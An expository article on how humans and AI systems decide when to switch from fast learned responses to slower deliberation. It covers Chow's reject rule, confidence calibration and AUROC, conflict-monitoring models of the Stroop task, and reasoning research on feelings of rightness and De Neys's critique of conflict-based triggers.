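# Switching from learned responses to fresh deliberation in unfamiliar situations

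## Learned defaults, deliberation and the decision to switch

People, animals and AI systems handle most situations with fast responses that they acquired earlier. These responses usually work in the conditions that shaped them but can fail when the conditions change. For example, a pedestrian who grew up in Britain, where traffic keeps left, looks to the right out of habit before crossing a street in Paris, where the nearest cars come from the left. Sabo, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use a similar traveller in *Multiple partially overlapping neural modules orchestrate conflict processing* to illustrate how an automatic response can compete with the one a situation requires.

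Looking right is a *default*, a fast response fixed by earlier learning, training or evolution and given without weighing alternatives afresh. The pedestrian could instead stop at the kerb, remember which country this is, work out where the cars will come from and then look. That is *deliberation*, any slower process that builds or compares options for the case at hand, by reasoning, search or simulating what would happen. The *trigger* is the mechanism that determines whether the default acts or deliberation begins. When it fires, the decision passes to something slower or more capable. This handover is called *escalation*, and it covers more than a person pausing to think. A small AI model escalates when it passes a query to a larger one, and so does a program that pauses for human input. The move from Britain to France is an instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations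 a system learned from and those it now meets.

Psychologists have divided thinking into a fast kind and a slow kind for decades. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook on fast AI decision models, traces the modern version to work on reasoning by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later named the two kinds System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the names famous. Critics such as Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that speed, effort and awareness don't reliably go together, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. The problem of when to switch remains whether or not they are right, because it arises wherever one process uses few resources and is ready beforehand while another uses more and adapts to the case.

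### Why defaults exist

The plainest reason not to deliberate over every decision is that deliberation takes longer and can cost more. Roitman puts specialised fast decision models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, against half a second to five seconds for a large language model that writes its answer out word by word. The language model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. Delay matters most when the situation keeps changing. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) describes an agent for the video game Doom in which a small model makes every decision in about 29 milliseconds and a larger reasoning model is used only when a signal triggers it. In the versions where the agent committed to the reasoning model's plans, a typical plan was based on a game state that was already 9 to 29 seconds old.

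In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives two further reasons for relying on methods that take little effort. Some calculations are beyond the agent who would have to do them, and in some settings simple rules reliably beat complicated ones. He writes about heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information, but the argument also applies to defaults in general.

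Thorstad also shows that such a rule can lead to bad choices. Suppose someone booking a hotel for a conference takes the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and includes breakfast. They will turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. He concludes that following the rule can be rational even though the resulting booking is not. A learned default should likewise be judged by how well it does across all the cases it is used on, rather than by one bad result, and a distribution shift changes those cases.

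### Deciding whether to deliberate

Finding out whether careful thought would be worthwhile can itself take thought. This complicates the natural advice for dealing with defaults that are sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong, which is to think carefully whenever it would be worthwhile.

Thorstad uses retirement savings as an example. The saver has to choose among sums of money, but also among ways of thinking about that choice, some quick and some laborious. Choosing well among ways of thinking itself takes some thinking, which can be done better or worse. Each further step has the same justification as the one before, and no step is obviously the last. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a paper on reasoning with limited resources, calls this Hamlet's problem, the problem of working out that one has thought enough and it is time to act.

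*On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) starts from the observation that people in daily life stop at some finite level of deciding how to decide, and addresses the puzzle of what makes stopping there rational. Some formal treatments extend the regress beyond every finite level, while *Defeasible Decisions* accepts that the top level of reasoning will be less than optimal.

Whatever the justification, the regress ends at a response that needs no further decision because evolution, practice or training has already installed it. The trigger for deliberation must be a response of this kind. A pedestrian who had to deliberate about whether to deliberate would restart the regress, so something quick must stop it, such as a moment of doubt or the habit of slowing down at any kerb abroad. But this quick response also formed in the old situations, so it may not occur in the new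 ones.

### The cost-benefit rule and Chow's version of it

The basic rule for a trigger is to switch to deliberation when the expected improvement over the default outweighs the downsides of deliberating. These downsides include the time, effort and computing power used, along with the effects of anything that happens in the meantime. If an hour's thought would lead to the same action as the default, there is no improvement, however unreliable the default felt.

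Measuring the gain from deliberating would require deliberating first and comparing the results afterwards, so the trigger has to use a proxy that takes little computation. Some AI systems learn to estimate the value of planning from past experience, while many simpler designs use the default's confidence in its answer.

Confidence has a neat theory behind it, which comes from pattern recognition. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as images of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Some classifiers may also decline to answer, which engineers call rejecting the input. C. K. Chow derived the best policy for declining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it as follows. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer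 costs 1, and a rejection costs some fixed amount c, between 0 and 0.5. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, while rejecting costs c, so the classifier should reject whenever

p ≤ 1 − c.

If abstaining carries a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer when p is above 0.8 and otherwise abstain. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that this requires knowing only whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. True values of 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same decision. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives a more general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. This rule also covers cases where some errors do more harm than others.

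Chow's rule is optimal when p is the true probability. A real classifier has only an estimate of p, and errors in that estimate can make the rule suboptimal.

### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, and deliberation is right 90% of the time but takes effort worth 0.1. Deliberating is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while acting on the default is worth p, the chance that the default is right. So the trigger should fire when confidence is below 0.8, its *threshold*, the value that the signal must cross. Chow's rule gives the same threshold, because c, the loss from escalating, is 0.1 in effort plus 0.1 from the mistakes that deliberation will still make, or 0.2.

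Suppose that in familiar cases the default is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence, so the trigger for deliberation doesn't fire. Each decision then yields 0.95, compared with 0.8 for deliberation. Two thirds of this 0.15 gain comes from avoiding the effort of deliberating, and the other third from the default being more accurate than deliberation in these cases.

After the situation changes, the default is right only 30% of the time, while we assume deliberation is still right 90% of the time. Escalating would be worth 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the default. But the default's confidence remains at 95%, well above the threshold, so escalation isn't triggered and each decision loses 0.5. One such loss cancels the savings from more than three familiar decisions.

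Adjusting the threshold does not help, because familiar and shifted cases have the same reported number. Any threshold that leaves the familiar cases to the default also leaves the shifted ones to it, and a threshold above 0.95 sends everything to deliberation. The effect on average performance depends on how common the shifted cases are. If they make up a tenth of all decisions, always using the default averages 0.885, which is better than the 0.8 from always deliberating, but a trigger that caught every shifted case would average 0.935. If they make up more than about 23%, always deliberating is better than always using the default.

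A trigger can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a failure to escalate when escalation would have helped, as in all the shifted cases above. A *false alarm* is an unnecessary escalation. In the example, keeping a wrong default loses 0.8, the average value of deliberating, while overriding a right one loses 0.2, the difference between a certain 1 and an average of 0.8. These figures assume that deliberation succeeds equally often whether the default is right or wrong. The first loss is four times the second, but at a confidence of 0.8 the default is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the expected losses from the two errors are equal.

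Thorstad points out that the only way to avoid all misses is to override the default every time, which removes the benefit of having a default. A sensible trigger will therefore produce some misses and some false alarms.

The slower process can also be less accurate. One of the small models that Bailo tested had been trained on the Doom task and chose the correct command 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the reasoning model. Passing decisions from this small model to the reasoning model never raised accuracy above what the small model achieved alone.

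### Calibration and sensitivity

The threshold calculation assumes that the default's confidence is accurate. Roitman stresses that such calculations hold only if the confidence is calibrated, and the shifted case shows how they fail when it isn't. But a working trigger needs more than calibrated confidence.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a person or a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers held with 75% confidence are correct (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). *Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Steyvers and Peters explain as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than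 a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, contrasts two invented models in which these properties vary separately. The table lists these models in its first two rows, followed by two more invented cases.

| What the system reports | Answers right | Calibration | AUROC | A trigger set at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 90% | Perfect | 0.5 | Never fires, so every error gets through |
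| 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 80% | Poor | 1 | Fires on every error and on nothing else |
| 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 80% | Poor | 1 | Never fires, though a threshold of 0.95 would catch every error |
| 95% on four fifths of answers (right on 95% of these), 50% on the rest (right on half) | 86% | Perfect | 0.8 | Catches 10 of every 14 errors, with one false alarm for each error caught |

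The first system's confidence is accurate on average but useless to a trigger, because it doesn't distinguish the one answer in ten that is wrong. The third system's confidence is badly inflated but ranks the answers correctly, so moving the threshold solves the problem. Engineers can often repair calibration after training by using examples with known answers to rescale the reported confidence until it matches how often the answers are correct. Rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change AUROC, so it doesn't help the first system. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the difference from the user's side, noting that poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, whereas a score with zero sensitivity contains no information.

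In real systems, too, a model's accuracy is separate from how informative its confidence is. Bailo compared five fast models that had not trained on Doom. All five chose the correct command between 54% and 60% of the time, but the AUROC of their confidence ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidence. Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to the reasoning model. This beat passing on a random 30% by 15 percentage points for the model with the most informative confidence, but was no better than random for the two with the least informative.

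Part of this spread came from the game listing the options in a fixed order. Shuffling them cut the top model's AUROC to 0.72 and its gain to 7 points. But the link between sensitivity and gain, which is what matters for building a trigger, held whether or not the options were shuffled.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both properties vary across tasks, domains and models. Sensitivity also depends on how good the system is at the task, so comparing the AUROC of a strong model with that of a weak one can be misleading.

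### Conflict, low confidence, novelty and impasse

Low confidence is one signal that could trigger the switch to deliberation, and writers often confuse it with three others. *Conflict* occurs when incompatible responses are active at the same time, as when a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. *Low confidence* is a system's own estimate that its response may well be wrong, and it can arise even when only one response is active. *Novelty* is how much the present situation differs from those the system learned from, regardless of the system's confidence. An *impasse* occurs when the available knowledge does not determine what to do next.

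Labels can add to the confusion. Bailo's agent has separate triggers for low confidence, standing still, failed commands, repeating the same command, and "novelty". The "novelty" trigger fires when the player has reached no new part of the map for 15 seconds, so it detects a lack of progress, which is nearly the opposite of unfamiliar surroundings.

The Paris crossing is also easy to misclassify. Sabo and colleagues treat it as conflict because the street calls for a different response from the automatic one, but a trigger can detect conflict only if both responses are active in the pedestrian's mind. A visitor who remembers that French traffic keeps right may notice the conflict, but one who is thinking about lunch has only the automatic response ready, doesn't doubt it, and sees no gap in what to do next. Novelty is the only one of the four signals present for this second visitor, so a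 trigger that relied on any of the other three would let them step off the kerb looking the wrong way.

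## Conflict between competing responses as a trigger

When a visitor at a Paris kerb has a habit of looking right but intends to look left, the clash between the two could itself trigger more care. This idea grew out of a gap in an influential model of everyday action, which Norman and Shallice proposed in *Attention to Action* (1980) and developed in a 1986 chapter.

### Contention scheduling and the supervisory system

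The basic unit of the model is the schema, a stored routine for a well-learned action such as braking or typing a letter. A schema's activation rises when the surroundings suit that action or when a larger routine that includes it starts. Starting to drive, for example, activates the schemas for steering, braking and changing gear. A schema takes control of behaviour once its activation passes a threshold.

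Several schemas are usually active together, and some need the same part of the body. Someone typing "very" can move one finger towards the "e" while another hits the "v", but the "v" and the "r" both need the left index finger. Schemas that conflict in this way inhibit one another. The most active one suppresses the others, so usually only one reaches its threshold. Norman and Shallice call this contention scheduling. It selects among defaults without deliberate attention and is enough for routine actions.

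The other part of the model is a supervisory attentional system. It influences the choice of action only indirectly, by adding activation to some schemas and taking it away from others. Contention scheduling then runs as before, so a strong habit can win even when someone means to do something else. In one example, a person went to the garage to drive to work and ended up putting on boots and a jacket for gardening.

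Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to need the supervisory system:

- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting
- carrying out actions that are new or poorly learned
- doing something that the person judges to be dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

Norman and Shallice also point to people with damage to the front of the brain. In one card-sorting test, the correct rule changes partway through, and these patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even after the examiner tells them it is wrong. Norman and Shallice attribute this to contention scheduling running without its supervisor, so that the strongest habit always determines the response.

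The list describes when people need the supervisory system, but not how the brain detects that need. For example, it includes tasks that someone "judges to be dangerous" without explaining how the person makes that judgement. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) objected that such theories treat control as a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

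### A measure of conflict

Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the brain monitors conflict between responses, and they turned conflict into a quantity that a simulation could compute. One of the main jobs of control is to prevent such conflict, so its presence is a sign of too little control. In the earlier AI architecture Soar, a conflict between incompatible rules was one of the impasses that set off problem-solving. Psychologists of reasoning have since looked for similar conflicts between intuitive answers.

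The main example is the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a printed colour word. People are slower on incongruent trials, where the word and ink colour differ, than on congruent trials, where the two match, because reading is more practised than naming colours.

In the simulation of an incongruent trial, a unit representing the instruction "name the colour" becomes active before the word appears. The word "red" in blue ink then activates one input unit for the word and another for the ink. The word unit activates the response "red", and the ink unit activates the response "blue". The word's connections are stronger, reflecting years of reading, but the instruction unit boosts the colour pathway. The two active responses inhibit each other until one is strong enough to be given as the answer.

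Botvinick and colleagues added one more unit to this existing model. It reads the activity of the response units and computes a quantity called energy. For two responses that inhibit each other with a strength of 1, energy is simply the product of their activations:

E = a₁ × a₂

If both responses have an activation of 0.5, the conflict is 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.09, and if one has 0.95 and the other 0, there is no conflict. In the full simulation, every kind of trial produces some energy because resting units are slightly active, but incongruent trials produce the most.

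The formula has no term for whether a response is correct, so it also gives zero for the visitor thinking about lunch, whose only active response is wrong.

The measure can also be high when all the competing answers are correct. Botvinick and colleagues simulated a task in which people complete a word from its first two letters. The letters "FI" activated "fish", "find", "fine" and "fire" together, all acceptable answers, and the model showed much more conflict than when it read a whole word.

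Brain imaging is consistent with this account. The proposed conflict detector is the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It becomes active on incongruent Stroop trials and when people have to think of a verb to go with a noun. In one study that Botvinick and colleagues review, the activity in the verb task was no longer detectable after people had practised the same nouns several times, but it returned when they were given a new list.

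This suggests that a conflict trigger can catch an unfamiliar situation that brings several weak, competing responses to mind, as a new noun does. It misses a changed situation that still brings one well-practised response to mind, because no other response competes with it. Practice makes default responses fast and reliable, but it also removes the competition that could later show that a default no longer fits.

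Sometimes the conflict signal arrives after the mistake. People who respond too quickly in these tasks often keep processing what they saw, and the right response becomes active just after they have given the wrong one. The two responses overlap, and Botvinick and colleagues use the resulting burst of conflict to explain a brain signal that peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin to make an error. By the same logic, someone who never thinks of the right response would get no warning from conflict.

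Botvinick and colleagues describe a related signal in an early self-driving system. In work from 1992, Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images. On an ordinary road, the network's output formed a single smooth peak around one steering direction. At a fork, both roads activated the output and distorted the peak. The system measured this distortion and used it as a signal that the network needed outside steering guidance.

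### From conflict to control

A trigger also needs to change what happens next. In Botvinick and colleagues' model, conflict on one trial sets the strength of control on the following one. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, give the equation as

C(t + 1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β only convert conflict into the right range. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old level of control carries over. When λ is 0.5, the latest trial accounts for half of the new level, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. When λ is 0.95, the latest trial accounts for only a twentieth, so control changes slowly. Botvinick and colleagues used 0.5 to reproduce adjustments from one trial to the next and 0.95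 to reproduce the effect of how common incongruent trials are.

In the Stroop model, more control means more input to the "name the colour" unit. Control rises and falls by degrees, so no single threshold marks the start of deliberation. This makes the model more a theory of paying closer attention than of working out what to do.

The equation also lowers control when conflict is low. A long run of congruent trials leaves the colour pathway with little support, so control is weakest when the first incongruent trial arrives. People behave this way too. In an imaging study by some of the same researchers, they were slower on incongruent trials when these were rare, and the anterior cingulate responded more strongly. A run of familiar cases before a distribution shift would have the same effect.

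In these simulations, conflict also affects only the strength of control, while the task instructions determine which response control should favour. A participant in a Stroop experiment knows to name the ink colour. People in an unfamiliar situation may have no such instruction, and then more control would only strengthen whatever goal they already had.

### Evidence from behaviour

The main behavioural evidence is that interference, the difference in speed between incongruent and congruent trials, is smaller after an incongruent trial. The model predicts this because conflict on the incongruent trial raises control for the next one.

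Bognar, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control adjustments are dependent on the level of conflict*, tested this on 347 students in Hungary, Italy and Singapore. The students had to identify the middle letter in a row of five and ignore its neighbours. All five letters matched on half the trials. On the others, the middle letter differed from either the two outermost letters (low conflict) or all four neighbours (high conflict).

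Mismatched letters slowed responses by 63 milliseconds on average. This slowing was about 15 milliseconds smaller after a trial with conflict. The reduction was larger after high conflict than after low conflict, as expected from a graded signal.

The experiment also tested a rival explanation, that people might expect the next trial to be like the last and respond faster when it is. In that case, the gap between matching trials and low-conflict trials should grow after a high-conflict trial, because neither repeats what came before. It shrank instead, which favours the conflict account. However, the gap between low-conflict and high-conflict trials did not shrink after high conflict and may even have grown slightly, which fits that account less well.

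Memory can produce a similar pattern without any change in control. With only a few stimuli, consecutive trials often repeat the same word or response, and some repetitions speed people up. A word may also appear more often with one colour than with others, so people can learn to use the word as a clue to the colour. Researchers now try to remove both effects by alternating between two separate sets of stimuli and balancing how often each combination appears, as Bognar and colleagues did with their letters.

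The reduction is less dependable in some other tasks. *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task* (Caisachana Guevara, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which people responded to a face and ignored a name printed across it. Four used the stricter design. In the other, people only had to report whether the face was male or female, and repetitions were possible.

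| Experiment | People | Stricter design | Slowing from a mismatched name | Reduction after conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | Yes | 48 ms | 8.4 ms, not significant |
| 2 | 51 | Yes | 53 ms | 7.6 ms, not significant |
| 3 | 40 | No | 54 ms | 20.5 ms |
| 4a | 40 | Yes | 56 ms | 16.4 ms |
| 4b | 40 | Yes | 90 ms | 12.6 ms |

Mismatched names slowed people down in every experiment, but the reduction in this slowing after conflict was largest where repetitions were possible. In Experiments 4a and 4b, people saw the face for longer than in the first two experiments and responded with both hands, and Caisachana Guevara and colleagues could not tell which of these changes mattered. In the four stricter experiments, the standard deviation of the reduction across people was between 36 and 53 milliseconds, several times the average reduction. Some of that spread is measurement noise, but the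 spread makes the effect a poor guide to how any one person will react.

Conflict therefore seems to increase control slightly under some conditions. But these experiments measure adjustments of a few hundredths of a second in tasks where people already know the rule, so they are weak evidence that conflict would make someone stop and reconsider a familiar course of action.

### Other explanations for the adjustment

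Even if control changes after conflict, the model may be wrong about what changes it. Blais and colleagues examined an experiment in which some colour words usually appeared in matching ink and others usually appeared in mismatched ink. The two kinds of word were mixed together, and word and ink matched on half of all trials. People still showed more interference from the words that usually matched. A single level of control for the whole task can't explain this, because participants couldn't know which kind of word was coming next.

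Blais and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times with two versions of the conflict model. In one version, conflict adjusted attention to all colours together, and interference was nearly the same for the words that usually matched (164.2 processing cycles) as for the others (163.5). In the other version, conflict adjusted attention only to the colour that had just appeared. Interference was then 191.5 cycles for the words that usually matched and 161.3 for the others, which reproduced the pattern in people.

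The second version also reproduced the finding that interference is smaller when a whole list contains many incongruent trials, so an effect that looks like general caution may come from learning about each item separately. But once stimulus repetitions were removed, it showed no reduction in interference after a conflict, whereas people still show some. Blais and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of control. To the extent that control is tied to items, it has no history of conflict to draw on when an item is unfamiliar.

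Another proposal is that people adjust in order to reduce the mild unpleasantness of conflict. Bognar and colleagues cite several studies in which pleasant or unpleasant stimuli, mixed in with the task, changed the size of the adjustment. Their own results can't distinguish between the two accounts, because more mismatched letters could produce both more conflict and more displeasure.

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen, who helped develop the conflict model, proposed a broader theory with Amitai Shenhav in 2013, called the expected value of control. It applies the cost-benefit rule for deliberation to control. For each possible amount of control, the brain estimates the likely reward and subtracts a penalty for the effort, then chooses the amount with the highest result. Conflict is still one sign that more control would be worth the effort.

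The two theories differ most when a task becomes very hard. If conflict alone sets the level of control, more conflict should always bring more control, but if value sets it, people should ease off once extra effort no longer improves their chances. Bognar and colleagues report that in another of their studies, adjustments grew with the perceived difficulty of the task up to a point and then became smaller, as the value theory predicts. A trigger that works this way could fail to activate in the hardest situations, where outside help may be most useful.

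It is also unclear how well people can raise control before a conflict occurs. Jiménez, Gallego and colleagues (2024), in *Decreasing the proportion of conflict does not help to exploit congruency cues*, told people that the ink colour on each Stroop trial would indicate whether the next trial was easy (congruent) or difficult (incongruent). In the first experiment, two of the four colours always came before a congruent trial and the other two before an incongruent one. People got no benefit from the cues, whether difficult trials were rare or common.

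Earlier experiments by the same group did find a benefit when a completely reliable cue appeared in the pause between trials. People can apparently prepare for conflict when they have a free moment, but they struggle to do it while responding to something else.

### Learning when to exert control

If the value of control has to be estimated, experience is the obvious source of the estimate. Elger Abrahamse and colleagues argued in 2016 that control is subject to associative learning. Jiménez and colleagues summarise this family of theories as saying that when the same demand for control keeps arising in one context, the context becomes linked to the control response and later triggers it. In *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018) built a formal model of how people learn when to exert control, which controlled process to use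 and how much effort to put in.

Such learning saves people from starting afresh in every situation, but it can also lead them to apply a lesson where it doesn't fit. *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* (Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who has learned that it is worth attending to a phone when a message arrives, and who then does so while driving.

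They tested a model in which each feature of a situation has a weight, learned from past rewards. The model adds up the weights of the features that are present and subtracts the cost of control:

value of control ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … − cost

Each f is a feature, such as blue ink or the word "red", and each w is that feature's learned weight. The cost includes the time taken, the effort of exerting control and the effort of changing from the previous setting. After each trial, the model compares the reward with its prediction and adjusts the weights.

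A model that only adds up feature weights will predictably overestimate the value of control for some combinations of features. Suppose that blue ink and the word "red" have each been a sign that control is worthwhile, and each has a weight of 1. The word "red" in blue ink then scores 2, so the model predicts that control is even more worthwhile there. If control is a bad choice for that combination, no set of weights on the separate features can fit all the cases.

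Bustamante and colleagues put 30 adults in this situation. On every trial, they could either read a word or name its ink colour, but only one of these earned points, and they had to learn which from the stimuli. In the first 320 trials, certain colours and certain words each came to signal that naming the ink, the more effortful task, would earn points. The next 200 trials included new combinations in which the colour and the word had both signalled ink naming, but reading the word now earned the points.

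Participants tended to name the ink color anyway, even though this was harder and earned fewer points, so laziness or fatigue can't explain their choice. The study compared these stimuli with other new ones for which reading also earned more points, but whose features had been neutral in the first phase.

The researchers also varied how often the second phase included stimuli with only one of the two features, for which naming the ink was still rewarded. These made up 0%, 20% or 50% of trials, depending on which of three groups a person was in. People who saw more of them made the mistake on the combined stimuli more often and earned fewer points. Naming the ink was rewarded on half of all trials in every group, so a general preference for the effortful task would not explain the difference. Each group had only ten people, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

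For a trigger, these mistakes are false alarms. An earlier experiment that Bustamante and colleagues discuss may show misses arising in the same way. Participants earned money for naming only some ink colours, and they did worse on mismatched stimuli when the word named a rewarded colour. According to the model, they exerted less control on these stimuli because they had often seen the same words in matching ink, where control wasn't needed. Bustamante and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of learning, or a preference for less effort, could produce the same result.

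The over-exertion in their own experiment was temporary. Participants got better at the combined stimuli over the second phase, with feedback after every answer showing the points they had won or missed.

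## Feelings of rightness in human reasoning

People in a Stroop experiment know the rule they are supposed to follow. Psychologists of reasoning study problems where the switch to deliberation is harder to trigger, because people have a quick answer that is often wrong and nobody warns them that it might be.

The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

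Base-rate problems set a stereotype against a proportion. In one version, a psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and draws one description at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out with friends on Friday nights to drink beer and listen to loud music. Many people answer that Jo is probably a man. But the sample has 199 women for every man, so Jo is more likely to be a man only if the description fits men more than 199 times as often as women.

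A few descriptions, such as one of a person who has given birth, would determine the answer regardless of the numbers. *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) avoided this by using only descriptions that a pilot study had shown to be moderately informative.

In the traditional explanation, the stereotype or the "10 cents" is a default answer, and people get the right answer only if they then deliberate. This does not explain what would make anyone check an answer that already seems fine.

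### Thompson's feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that a quick answer comes with a judgement about how right it feels, which she named the feeling of rightness. In a talk, *INSTINCT VS REASON*, she distinguished this judgement from the content of the intuition. People tend to keep an answer without much further thought when the feeling is strong, and are more likely to deliberate when it is weak.

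Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook tested this in 2011 with a procedure now called the two-response method. Participants read a problem, give the first answer that comes to mind and rate how right it feels. The problem then appears again, and they can take as long as they like to give a final answer. Later versions add a strict deadline or a memory task to the first stage to minimize deliberation.

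The weaker the feeling of rightness, the longer people spent rethinking and the more often they changed their answer. *Commentary: Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, a defence of using response times in this research, cites the link with rethinking time as evidence that such feelings help determine how much people deliberate. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a hard problem could both weaken the feeling and take longer to solve. Overall, Thompson's participants also spent little time rethinking and hardly ever changed their answer, as Bago and De Neys (2017) note in *Fast logic?*.

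### Signs of doubt in biased reasoners

Suppose Jo belongs to a sample with more women than men but fits a male stereotype. Someone who decides that Jo is a man may have ignored the group sizes, or may have sensed a problem and gone with the stereotype anyway. In 2008, Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic investigated this by asking people to think aloud. Those who chose the stereotype hardly ever mentioned that the sample contained more women.

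But they took longer to answer these problems than control versions with the numbers swapped, where the stereotype and the group sizes both pointed to a man. A later brain-imaging study found that the anterior cingulate cortex, which the Stroop model treats as a conflict detector, was more active during the conflict problems. The increase was just as clear when people answered wrongly.

The brain could register a conflict without the signal affecting reasoning, so De Neys and colleagues looked for an effect on confidence. They gave 247 students three base-rate problems with a conflict and three without, and asked after each how confident they were, from 0% to 100%. Another 147 students did a similar experiment on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination more probable than one of its parts. For example, after reading that Bill is unimaginative and was good at mathematics,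 people tend to think it more likely that he is an accountant who plays in a rock band than that he plays in a rock band.

In both experiments, students who gave the biased answer were less confident in it than in their answers to the control problems. Many biased reasoners therefore seem to have some doubt, even if they can't say why. But the students rated their confidence only after answering, so the experiments don't show whether the doubt arose early enough to be useful.

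Some biased reasoners show no doubt. In another standard problem, people win a prize for drawing a red marble from either a small tray, where 1 marble in 10 is red, or a large one, where 9 in 100 are. Many choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. Most of them are less confident than on a control problem, but a sizable minority are not. The slower responses to base-rate problems appear when the groups are as lopsided as 995 to 5, but can vanish when the proportions are less extreme.

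The drop in confidence also depends on age. De Neys and colleagues repeated their experiment with 109 adolescents aged about 13 and 126 aged about 16, and the younger group showed no drop. The researchers had predicted this because the brain's ability to monitor conflict is still developing at that age. Another possible explanation is that people have to know a principle well before breaking it can bother them.

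### Correct answers at the first attempt

If deliberation corrects the default, people who end up with the right answer should usually start with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys tested this with base-rate problems and with logical arguments whose conclusions could be believable without following from the premises. (All flowers need water and roses need water, but that doesn't prove that roses are flowers.) Each of their four experiments used a different method to keep people from deliberating before their first answer: instructions alone, a tight deadline, a second task to occupy their attention, or the deadline and second task together.

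Correct first answers were frequent in all four, and they came quickly and with high confidence. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews similar results for the bat-and-ball problem and for moral dilemmas. People rarely replace a wrong first answer with a right one after thinking. More often, those who finish with the right answer had it from the start.

De Neys also cites a large 2020 study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll made deliberation harder on a wide range of these problems. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, so the chance to deliberate produced about one extra right answer for every ten problems. By the cost-benefit rule, deliberating on all ten is worthwhile only if that one answer is worth more than the total effort. A trigger that picked out the problem where deliberation would help would therefore be valuable.

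No deadline can rule out that people deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys concedes this, and adds that the theory does not specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. Dewey also argues in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation* that producing an answer is different from choosing it. In the Jo problem, both "man" and "woman" might come to mind quickly, while deliberation still makes people more likely to settle on "woman".

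### De Neys's argument about the trigger

De Neys uses the early correct answers as part of a larger argument about how deliberation starts. He argues against what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to problems like these.

1. People do not deliberate all the time, so something has to start it. Sometimes no answer comes to mind, or somebody else points out a mistake, but people also need to catch errors without such help.
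2. On the usual account, deliberation starts because the quick answer conflicts with the correct one.
3. Nobody can detect that conflict until both answers are present.
4. If only deliberation can produce the correct answer, both are present only after deliberation has already run.
5. The conflict therefore can't be what starts deliberation, unless the fast system can produce both answers and does the monitoring itself.

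De Neys considers several solutions. One is that an easy form of deliberation might check the default answer. But if easy deliberation is enough to produce the correct answer, that answer never required effortful thought, and if it isn't enough, there is nothing to compare with the default. Adding a third system to compare the other two doesn't help, because it couldn't make the comparison until deliberation had produced an answer.

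Another possibility is that people run both kinds of thinking at once. They would waste effort whenever the quick answer was good enough. They would also have to choose between waiting for the slow answer, which loses the benefit of speed, and acting before they know whether the two agree. The remaining possibility is that people never start deliberating on their own. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but says it can't explain why some people reach the supposedly deliberate answer without help.

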